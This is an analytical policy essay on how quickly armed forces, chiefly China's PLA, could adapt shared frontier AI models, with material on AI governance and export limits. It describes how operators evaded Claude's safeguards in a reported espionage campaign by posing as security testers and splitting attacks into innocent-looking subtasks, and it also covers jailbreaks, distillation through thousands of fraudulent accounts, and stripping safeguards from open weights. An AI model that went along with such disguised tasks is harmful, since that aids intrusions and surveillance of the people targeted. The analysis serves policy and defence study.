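In the two July notices, dated eight days apart, the army sought a model to help its doctors and a model for its hackers to practise breaking into computers. DeepSeek models would suit both purposes. These are the two uses that the leader in the running example hopes to keep separate. The notices don't specify whether two units would share one copy, but because the weights are open, they wouldn't need anyone's permission to do so.

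Defenders also practise on cyber ranges, but the phrase "intelligent attack" suggests that this one was meant at least partly for offence. The committees did not identify any live PLA operation that used DeepSeek. A military unit in Anhui Province had already advertised for a cyber range in March 2025, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The same study found a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

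A PLA request for proposals can come years before any working system. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) treats thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024 as evidence of the PLA's priorities and ambitions, and they are evidence of little beyond that. Some requests lead to contracts. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private firm of 266 people, has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for integrating DeepSeek into its systems. But in February 2026 the PLA barred the firm from bidding for a year for submitting false documents, so even a signed contract doesn't guarantee a working product.

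The notices probably exaggerate how many of the PLA's AI projects work, but they probably also miss many projects. The PLA has no reason to advertise its most sensitive work on a public website, and an officer can download DeepSeek onto a spare server without any notice being published.

The most suggestive item in the House report is a series of visits to the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu (Z.ai) by people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence agencies normally use that phrase for a judgement that is credible and plausible but not sufficiently corroborated.

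The report does not describe the visitors' discussions. The PLA had sought Zhipu's models for an office network as early as October 2024, so the visitors may have come about routine business such as a maintenance contract. They may also have wanted early use of Zhipu's hacking model. The committees devoted an annex to the subject and added a classified annex to the report, so they may know more than they published.

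The purpose of the investigation also affects how to read it. The House Select Committee on the CCP, one of the two committees involved, describes it in its announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), as an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. Two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released the findings and called for keeping such models out of federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. Evidence that the PLA uses the same models helps their case. That is no reason to think the notices are false, but the chairmen had little reason to dwell on the many notices unrelated to AI.

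### An espionage campaign run with Claude

Records of operations are rarer. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

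The operators chose each target and told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software then divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords in sensitive systems and the final choice of what to steal.

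Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, write an attack and gain access, while a person took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the next step. Even at ten minutes per target, one person could have approved that stage for all 30 targets in five hours. In another example, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort the contents by their intelligence value, while the operator needed five to twenty minutes.

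Those figures leave out the time the operators lost to Claude's mistakes. Its output included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work and publicly available information labelled as important discoveries, so people had to check it. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, as the Zero Energy results showed, so these errors are probably a poor guide to what a similar group would face now.

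The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools and wrote code mainly to connect them to Claude. Anthropic first offered Claude Code in February 2025, so the group had at most seven months to build its system around it. This is the best-documented time for converting a commercial model to military or intelligence use, and the group did it without the model's weights or Anthropic's consent.

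Outside specialists, including the security expert Dan Tentler, doubted the headline figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The figure is hard to check because Anthropic inferred it from the speed and number of requests and did not explain how it counted a unit of work. Anthropic also named no victims, published no technical traces that other investigators could look for, and gave little of its evidence for blaming the Chinese state. China's foreign ministry said that the accusation lacked evidence and that China opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025).

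Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, so it can gain from a story about AI attacks, though telling this one meant admitting that spies had fooled its own product. The exact share of the work done by AI matters less than the critics suggest. Even if people did half of it, the group still broke into real organisations with a tool that any programmer could rent. But nobody has shown that the tool got the group into places it could not have reached before. Chinese state hackers had broken into foreign ministries for years without Claude, and a handful of successes in 30 attempts is not clearly better than their earlier record.

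### Claude in the police station

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Chinese officials or their contractors carried out several of them.

A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code to collect online comments, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote a manual so the rest of the bureau could do the same. Another operation, probably run for the authorities that manage religious affairs, compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong. Anthropic says that one unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month.

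An operation in Syria came closest to military intelligence work. Its operator spoke no Arabic and wanted informants who could report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude wrote recruitment messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in and advised on whether the messages were convincing. It refused several requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic assessed with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

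Adapting commercial models in these cases took almost no engineering. The state security bureau needed a template for its reports and a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst. A better model may improve a routine summary only slightly, but the religious affairs desk was also doing the work of many teams with one office, and a government could use the labor saved to watch more people.

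State work can be hard to tell from private work, as with a group in the city of Changsha. The group targeted about 50 organisations and had Claude search security products continuously for unknown flaws. One part of its system flagged more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group also ran 13 AI agents that collected material from American military websites, such as military doctrine and public contract notices. Yet two of its members were undergraduates, and it concentrated its hands-on break-ins on Chinese victims, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic called it an espionage operation but did not say that the state ran it.

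None of these cases involves a known PLA unit. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they don't show what share of Chinese use is harmful. In a separate 30-day check on institutions linked to adversarial states, which it did not name, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A supplier opening its model to a rival's scientists should probably expect a similar mixture, including a few projects it would badly want to stop.

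### How much the American models added

The police unit could have used DeepSeek openly and for very little money. Using Claude meant evading Anthropic's ban on China, risking the loss of the account in the middle of a job, and showing a foreign company the names of people the unit was watching. Officials who accepted all that presumably thought the American model was better. But they may just have been careless, or used whatever a reseller offered cheaply. One analyst's habits also don't amount to a policy.

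The PLA's documents, however, suggest that hosted models are useful to it mainly for unclassified work and for collecting answers to train on. Unit 96941 would not trust an outside model with classified material, and the May notice required models that worked without an internet connection. Model weights would be much more useful to the PLA because it could run them offline. But it can already do that with DeepSeek and Qwen, so the weights of an American model would help only to the extent that the model was better than the best Chinese one.

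That difference was probably useful for hacking in 2025. In testimony to the House Select Committee, Mahmood (2026) cited a figure from the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months. With that lag, the group Anthropic caught using Claude in September 2025 would have had an equally good Chinese model by about April 2026. Using Claude would have brought its campaign forward by up to seven months, and by less if it could have managed with a weaker model and more people.

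Later events are consistent with this estimate but don't prove it. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A Chinese model was thus being used in serious break-ins about a year after the Claude campaign, though nothing in those reports shows that the attacker was a state.

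American models may also have helped the PLA indirectly, by helping to train the Chinese models it now buys. A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got past several Chinese models' usual answers about their origins. According to Cheung, Qwen-Max, Alibaba's model, then gave answers naming it as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's answers named OpenAI as its developer. This suggests that American models helped train them, but a model can also pick up these names from the many ChatGPT and Claude outputs on the web. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has said that the government found American watermarks in many Chinese models, which would be stronger evidence if anyone outside the government could examine it. Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3 through distillation.

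Even critics of distillation think its contribution is limited. Cheung calls its role in Chinese AI problematic but not decisive. Chan, another witness before the House Select Committee, testified that it can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain the Chinese laboratories' progress, since their published research contains real innovations. The think tank CNAS (2026) emphasises that distillation also leaves scarce Chinese chips free for other work, because American computers generate the answers.

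CNAS also notes that Unit 61716, which handles psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system built on DeepSeek. If distillation from American models brought DeepSeek's abilities forward by a few months, it may have brought that system forward by up to the same amount, or not at all. The unit would still have needed the firm to build the rest of the system.

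## What armed forces need besides the model

Any army that receives a shared model still has work to do, just as the PLA unit needed a firm to build a system around DeepSeek. This is the best reason to think that sharing a model would be less dangerous than its test scores suggest. The United States is the most useful case for checking this, because its forces gained a way to use leading American models on classified networks in late 2024, and officials and journalists have described what happened next in some detail.

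### Money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, explains the uneven spread of military innovations with his adoption-capacity theory. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of Horowitz's book of that name, a state needs both the money to buy or build a technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains or operates. Even a cheap innovation can therefore spread slowly. For example, the theory implies that rigid terrorist groups will be slow to adopt suicide bombing, although it costs very little.

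If the leader gives its model away, the rival avoids much of the expense, though it must still pay for chips. The theory's forecast then depends mostly on organisation, which is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age as a sign of rigidity, and critics replied in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, that size would have been a better indicator. The PLA is both old and enormous, so it should be slow to adopt the model by either measure, but neither can be used to estimate how many months adoption would take.

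*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. The comparison suggests looking at how long armies took to make use of electricity.

### Forty years of electricity

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) trace military uses of electricity from the mid-1800s, mainly up to the end of the First World War. They treat electricity as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has many uses and brings its full benefits only when people change other things to suit it. A factory that simply replaced its steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work accordingly. In America this took until the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions.

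Armed forces were just as slow. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet first carried radios in 1900, but in 1914 the Royal Navy still had only a "patchy global network". Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers thought that having to obey orders received at sea would threaten their authority on board.

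Electricity also strengthened armies indirectly, through factories. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity with much of this kind of growth. A model shared for civilian industry could similarly strengthen a rival's armed forces without the rival breaking any promise about military use.

Ding and Dafoe argue that the countries with the strongest electrical industries gained the most militarily from electricity, and they don't count buying one dynamo as adopting it. Russia's navy was the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle, in 1904, yet Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on foreign parts. In 1914 one of the two main Russian armies at Tannenberg had 25 telephones. The Germans could read that army's messages, and captured 100,000 men. Russian submarines, however,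 were close to British standards, which suggests that general backwardness doesn't fully explain why Russia lagged in military uses of electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore doubt Horowitz's suggestion that commercially driven AI might spread quickly and narrow the gap between armies.

If AI followed electricity's timetable, starting from the advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that countries may now be adopting technologies faster. One case also can't establish a timetable, and this one is about how long electricity took to become widespread in armed forces. Individual uses came much sooner. French troops used searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870–71, at about the time the first practical dynamo appeared. Russia jammed Japanese radios only four years after the British fleet first carried radios.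 In 1914, governments already had reason to worry about rivals' codebreakers, although aircraft would lack good radios for another twenty years.

### What has to be in place

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) lists the main requirements for adapting a civilian model to military use: research for the particular task, suitable hardware, testing, and compatibility with existing systems. Hickey argues that general-purpose models reduce these requirements because they switch between tasks so easily. That is plausible for the research, but American experience suggests that much of the rest is still needed. The fullest account of that experience is *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026). Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed officials, engineers and people who had served in Ukraine.

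An army has to run the model on computers that it trusts with secrets, and it needs enough chips there to answer questions all day. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that once the ideas behind AI are public, the advantage goes to whoever has the infrastructure and people to act on them. Installing a model on such computers is slow work. In 2026 a contract dispute forced the Pentagon to look for a replacement for Anthropic's Claude, and President Trump allowed six months for the change. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he couldn't "just turn on a few other models that easily", according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

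The model also needs data, which armies tend to keep in incompatible formats on separate machines. Drew Cukor, who ran the Pentagon's Project Maven in its early years, recalled that analysts had spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If he was right, a model that only did the analysis would have saved them at most about 3 percent of their time. Many armed services don't even keep the data. An official on the US Navy's AI task force told reporters that the Navy captured only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced.

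Connecting a model to sensors and weapons takes further engineering. Before Maven, staff moved each target by hand through eight or nine separate systems, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Weight and power limit what can run on a small drone. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models small enough for such hardware perform about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions, and that reasoning models take too long over each decision. Ukrainian drones get by with much simpler AI, to which a foreign frontier model would add little. A guidance module costing about $300 helps a drone find its way without a pilot's signal, and such assistance has raised the proportion of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

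Armed forces also have to test the system. American law requires new weapons to be tested in realistic combat conditions. Northrop Grumman won a contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system but now sometimes takes two weeks. One Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." That approach works for a cheap drone but would be reckless for an air-defence network.

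Staff need training as well. American soldiers who operate larger drones train for at least a year, while Ukrainian soldiers estimate that pilots of small drones need about three months to become minimally effective.

The hardest part is deciding how to fight with the new system. In 2006, an American task force in Iraq paired drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander said mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with an ageing drone, the Shadow, but only as a stopgap for the scout helicopters it was retiring. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apaches could. Some units deployed without their Shadows, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler, whose squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing, blames a culture in which officers reported success and had few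 ways to report failure.

Commanders can also refuse to use a tool they have. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI-based software update, unsure how the system would behave in combat.

Whether these delays protect the leader depends on how much of the work the rival can do in advance. Nobody has measured this, so the entries below are judgements based on the American cases.

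| Input | Can an army prepare it with an older model? | Extra work when a better model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Secure computers | Yes | More chips, if the model is larger |
| Classified data | Yes | Very little |
| Links to sensors and weapons | Mostly | Adjusting and checking the connections |
| Testing | It can build the test sites and write the scenarios | Running the tests again |
| Trained staff | Mostly | A short course |
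| Doctrine | Mostly | Revision, if the model makes new tactics possible |
| Commanders' trust | Partly | Fresh experience, because the model may fail in new ways |

An army can prepare most of the slow inputs without the newest model, so one that has done so could get close to the largest head start calculated earlier. The PLA's requests for command servers and cyber ranges count as such preparation if they lead to working systems.

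### The American timetable

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The Pentagon founds Project Maven, at first to find objects in drone video |
| March 2023 | Anthropic first releases Claude |
| November 2024 | Palantir, Maven's main contractor, announces that it will bring Claude to classified networks |
| Early 2026 | News organisations report that US forces used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the war with Iran |
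| March 2026 | The Pentagon decides to make the Maven Smart System a permanent, budgeted programme |

The announcement about classified networks came about 20 months after Claude's first release, and the first reported operation came roughly 14 months later. Anthropic had released newer versions by November 2024, so the delay for any one version was shorter. Forces may also have used Claude in secret before 2026. It remains unclear how they used it in the Maduro raid.

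The last stage was fairly quick because the Pentagon already had a platform to put the model in. The Maven Smart System shows commanders a single map that combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. A user can pick a target that the software has found, compare the available aircraft or missiles, order the strike and watch the result. In 2024 the version used by the American command in the Middle East drew on 179 sources of data, according to CSIS. A rival without such a platform would have to build one, though this might take less than the seven years between Maven's founding and Claude's arrival. The Americans were slowed by having to work out what to build and by losing Google as a partner in 2018.

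The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The reduction would probably be smaller in a war, which is harder than an exercise. The exercises mostly took place before Claude reached classified networks, so most of the reduction in staff must have come from older kinds of AI and from joining up the data.

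There is much less evidence on what a frontier model added. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets staff could process in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that Claude had raised it to 5,000. Nobody has published the records behind these figures.

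Even if the official is right, the pace of strikes would have depended on the supply of aircraft and munitions and on commanders' judgement, because processing was no longer the limit. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day, and could process nearly fifteen times as many, although some of those were presumably unsuitable. Steckler also thinks the bombing struggled to produce favourable strategic results, so a rival that copied Maven would strike faster but would not necessarily be more likely to win.

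Office work moved much faster. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models, 54 days after the order to build it, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). By August 2026 it had 1.7 million active users, more than 42 percent of the defence workforce. On 19 May, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to the Pentagon and the public on the same day. Joshua Marcuse, who wrote the article, works for Google and helped with the project, so he had reason to present it favourably. His user figures don't measure military benefit, since they include staff who use the service for routine tasks such as summarising a travel policy. But the same-day release does show that armed forces can begin using a new model within a day once the service around it exists.

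The Pentagon wants this speed across the department. Its January 2026 strategy calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release and sets up a board that can waive some of the department's rules on testing, contracts and hiring. War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that broad use is the harder task because it takes policy, staff and infrastructure that most offices lack.

Physical systems have been slower to arrive. In 2023 the Pentagon promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months through its Replicator programme. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered hundreds. Two officials involved blamed bureaucracy. They said the selection committee was drawn from the separate services, and that for one drone, one office was responsible for the aircraft and another for its munition.

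The latest remedy is a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners aim to nominate a commander by 7 January and reach "initial operational capability" by 1 October 2027. Reorganisation therefore takes at least a year even when the drones exist and the defence secretary is in a hurry. It could take longer because a new command of this type needs legislation, although according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The target date is 21 years after the successful experiment with drones and Apaches in Iraq.

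### Whether the PLA would take as long

Outsiders can't date the PLA's steps this closely, because it publishes what it wants to buy far more often than it reports what works. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026), a scholar at Peking University, describes obstacles that both countries' armed forces face, including opaque algorithms and unreliable data. He emphasises that AI will be used at many points within very large systems of people and machines, the same integration problem that Steckler describes. China's leaders want the PLA to be basically modernised by 2035 and world-class by mid-century. Those targets suggest that the leaders expect a long reorganisation, but they don't help much in predicting when any one use of AI will be ready.

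The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has few commanders who have relied on software under fire and few wartime recordings to train or test a model on. The Americans, by contrast, started Maven with more drone video from Iraq and Afghanistan than their analysts could watch. The PLA also has fewer advanced chips than the Americans, and it has barred at least one large supplier of DeepSeek systems for submitting false documents.

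A shared model would not remove any of these obstacles. If the PLA's main obstacle to using AI in some area is a shortage of data or officers who distrust the software, a better model would let it start only slightly sooner.

China has the advantage in manufacturing. Chinese companies make over 80 percent of the world's commercial drones, and American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earths. One American manufacturer told reporters that building drones in the United States without Chinese parts was "literally 100 times more expensive". China also has many engineers and several of the world's leading AI companies, so by Ding and Dafoe's reasoning it looks more like Britain in 1914 than Russia in 1914. Their theory predicts slow adoption, but it also implies that China is one of the few countries that could make full use of a shared model.

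The American timetable also mostly reflects peacetime conditions. Steckler expects that a total war with a major power would reduce most of the barriers, but not the shortage of factories or the difficulty of integrating new systems at scale. A government that planned to start a war could remove many of the barriers beforehand.

### Letting the model do the work

Much of the integration described so far is writing software, and AI agents can now do a good deal of that. CSIS notes that agents could in principle write and test Maven's code, though neither the Pentagon nor its contractors have said whether agents do this. GenAI.mil's users had built 100,000 custom agents by August, with tools that require little or no programming. In Ukraine, engineers spend hours fitting AI software to each kind of homemade drone, and an agent might do much of that work too.

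This affects the head start, because the earlier calculation assumed that preparation takes the same time with or without the shared model. Suppose a better model makes software work s times as fast, and the rival's laboratories would need L months to match it. Its army begins a programming job that would take more than L months at the old speed. If the model is shared, the army works faster from the first day. Otherwise, it spends L months at the old speed on work that would have taken L/s months with the better model. Sharing the model therefore saves L − L/s months, which can never exceed the lag. With a lag of five months, a model that doubles the army's speed saves two and a half months, and one that makes it five times as fast saves four. The saving applies even if the finished system contains no frontier model, as with the $300 drone module.

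Agents help less with the other steps. They can run simulated trials, but armed forces still have to test drones in real rain and smoke and persuade ships' captains to install updates, and factories still need motors and batteries.

Cyber operations skip most of these steps. The group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 had no weapons to connect, and it took its data from the networks it broke into. It rented the model over the internet, so it didn't need a secure computing centre. An established spy agency would be more careful about secrecy, but it would start with its own tools and staff. Routine analysis needs little more than cyber operations do, at least when the material is ordinary text the agency already holds.

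### From weeks to years

These are estimates of conversion time rather than head start. They assume an army with trained staff and working computers.

| Use | Likely conversion time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | A day on an existing service; about two months to build one | Measured in the US, by a supplier's employee |
| Translating and sorting ordinary text | Weeks | Inferred from a Chinese state security bureau that evaded Anthropic's ban and used hosted Claude with little more than a prompt and a report template |
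| Cyber operations | Weeks with existing tools; up to seven months without | Weeks are inferred; seven months is the observed limit for one group |
| New software for drones already in service | Weeks in wartime; a year or two in peacetime | Ukraine's approval times are on record; the rest is inferred |
| Choosing targets from classified data | About a year with a platform like Maven; several years without | First figure from the dates of one American case; second inferred |
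| A new cheap drone | Just under a year at best | Observed for LUCAS, an American copy of an Iranian design |
| A large autonomous aircraft | Seven years or more | Observed for the Fire Scout; inferred for newer AI |
| Reorganising a whole force around AI | Decades | Inferred from electricity |

The evidence is better for uses that take little time to set up than for those that take longer. American forces and Chinese hackers have already used commercial models, and we know roughly when they started. The long estimates are based on older machines and on organisations that had no AI agents, so they are more likely to be too long than too short. The drone estimates could change soonest, because cheap hardware is already plentiful and much of the remaining work is software.

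## Whether a supplier's limits on use hold

An army could put a shared model to some uses within weeks, so a limit on those uses would have to work almost from the first day. Suppliers have tried to limit use by writing conditions into licences, monitoring what customers do, leaving dangerous skills out of a model's training, or keeping the model and handing over only its results. Most of these suppliers have been companies protecting a product, so their record is an imperfect guide to how well a state would protect a military lead.

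### Promises on paper

Meta's licence for Llama barred military use, but PLA researchers built ChatBIT on it and published a paper about the work. Anyone who read the paper could have detected the breach, but this made little difference because Meta could not take back the weights and had no other penalty that would matter to a Chinese military academy.

A government has a reason to keep its promise if p × D is greater than g, where g is the value of military use, p is the chance that the supplier finds out, and D is the loss the government would then suffer. With ChatBIT, p was close to 1 but D was close to zero. The supplier might severely punish a navy for fine-tuning a shared model in a locked building, so D could be large, but p would be small because the supplier probably wouldn't find out.

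Some licences don't even require the promise. Moonshot allows anyone to use, modify and distribute its open-weight model Kimi K3, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Certain businesses that sell access to the model must sign a separate agreement, and products with enough users or revenue must carry Moonshot's branding. Neither condition applies to internal use, which the licence defines as use that doesn't make the software, its outputs or its abilities available to third parties. An army that kept the model to itself would seem to fit that definition. The conditions protect Moonshot's income and wouldn't prevent a rival state from using the model for military purposes.

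An agreement between two governments would be a stronger constraint than a licence, because the leader could respond to a breach by imposing tariffs or ending other cooperation. It would also need wording that both sides interpret in the same way. India read "peaceful purposes" as allowing a nuclear explosion, and AI leaves even more room for interpretation. If a hospital asks the shared model to search its patient-record software for security flaws, that is a civilian use by any definition. But hospitals in the leader's country may run the same software, and an attacker would want the list of flaws. The hospital could pass the list to its own country's army, which would never need to use the model itself.

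### Watching accounts and closing them

A supplier that hosts its model can, in principle, check whether customers are keeping their promises, because every question passes through its computers. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Reuters it monitors for breaches of its ban on China, which also covers firms under Beijing's control.

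Chinese companies have evaded Anthropic's limits on access, if Anthropic's accusations are right. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, in a letter reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

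Those figures come to about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account if divided evenly. A busy programmer could easily reach that in a morning, so no single account needed to look suspicious. To notice such a campaign, a supplier has to find something that thousands of accounts have in common, such as similar questions or a shared source of payment, and the customer will try to vary these.

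The figures are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with Alibaba. China's government rejects American accusations of this kind in general. Alibaba has said that its designation by the United States as a "Chinese military company" had "no basis in fact or law", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, but that objection does not address the claim about Claude. Anthropic's claim is about copying a model's abilities, and nobody has shown that the PLA received anything from this campaign.

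Copying can still get around a supplier's limits on use, because a limit on an account does not apply to a model trained on the answers that account receives. Anthropic has warned that a model copied this way, through distillation, may lose the safety protections of the original. But Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, described distillation to Reuters as moving "selected capabilities" into a cheaper system under local control, and said that distilled models remain weaker than the ones they learn from.

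A deal between governments could prevent military users from getting access through false accounts. The leader could issue accounts only to 200 named hospitals, rather than sell to anyone with a credit card, and refuse every question that isn't about medicine. Refusing everything outside medicine should be easier than recognising every dangerous question, as a company with a general product must. An army clerk who used a hospital's account to translate intercepted phone calls would stand out.

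A skilled user could disguise the work better than the clerk. The group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 disguised its attack by dividing it into small, innocent-looking jobs. Users also find jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model it had just released, without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, and suspected that no supplier could prevent narrower jailbreaks, which work only in particular circumstances.

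Anthropic therefore relies on catching misuse as well as preventing it, and keeps customers' data for 30 days to help detect it. In the running example, the rival's hospitals would send questions about their patients to a foreign company that kept those questions for a month. A supplier could store less data, but that would make misuse harder to catch.

The statement also records how quickly a supplier can withdraw hosted access. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an American government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. It couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day. The government had apparently learned of a jailbreak, which Anthropic considered minor. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government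 lifted the order on 30 June. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then.

So the supplier can cut off access, even if in this case it did so crudely. How much that would hurt an army depends on what the army uses the model for. An intelligence desk that used it to translate messages would lose that ability immediately. A hacking team that had already used the model to write an exploit would keep the exploit, and a missile designer would keep the finished calculations. Cutting off access is therefore most useful against work that needs the model every day. The supplier also has to know when to do it, and a disguised user may give it no reason to.

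### Leaving abilities out

A supplier that hands over a model's weights can't see what users ask the model or cut off their access. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the House Homeland Security Committee reports that anyone can strip such safeguards from released weights with a few thousand dollars of computing. A more promising approach is to avoid teaching the model the dangerous skill.

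Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model's hacking ability had risen steadily during training, although the company had not set out to develop it. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training text and security tasks among the practice exercises (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

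Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on everything. The test used flaws researchers had recently disclosed in real software, including the core of the Linux operating system. Each model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice with the usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's results for these and two other models.

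| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the hacking material left in | 90.5% |

The new training added about 57 points to the predecessor's score, and removing the hacking material lowered the score by 9.5 points, or one-sixth of the gain. The removal also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks, but for an agency with a list of possible targets, a tool that works four times in five is nearly as useful as one that works nine times in ten. The figures come from Moonshot's private test, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison, but the company had little reason to publish such a modest result if it had a better one.

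The cut was small, probably because hacking is largely ordinary programming skill. Anyone who can read a large program, understand why it fails and fix it can do much of what an attacker does. To make a larger cut, Moonshot would have had to remove some of the programming ability that most of its customers want.

Filtering has worked better on knowledge that appears in fewer places. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of small language models (6.9 billion weights each), then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The models resisted relearning it well, even after training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about the removed subject. This resistance lasted over ten times longer than that of models given protections after training, and the researchers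 measured no loss in unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone included it in a prompt.

That exception matters a great deal if the recipient is a state. Filtering may stop an amateur who doesn't know what to ask or where to look, but a weapons laboratory can supply the documents the model lacks from its own library. The laboratory wants a frontier model to help it reason about those documents. A state also has the computers and patience for far more fine-tuning than the researchers tried.

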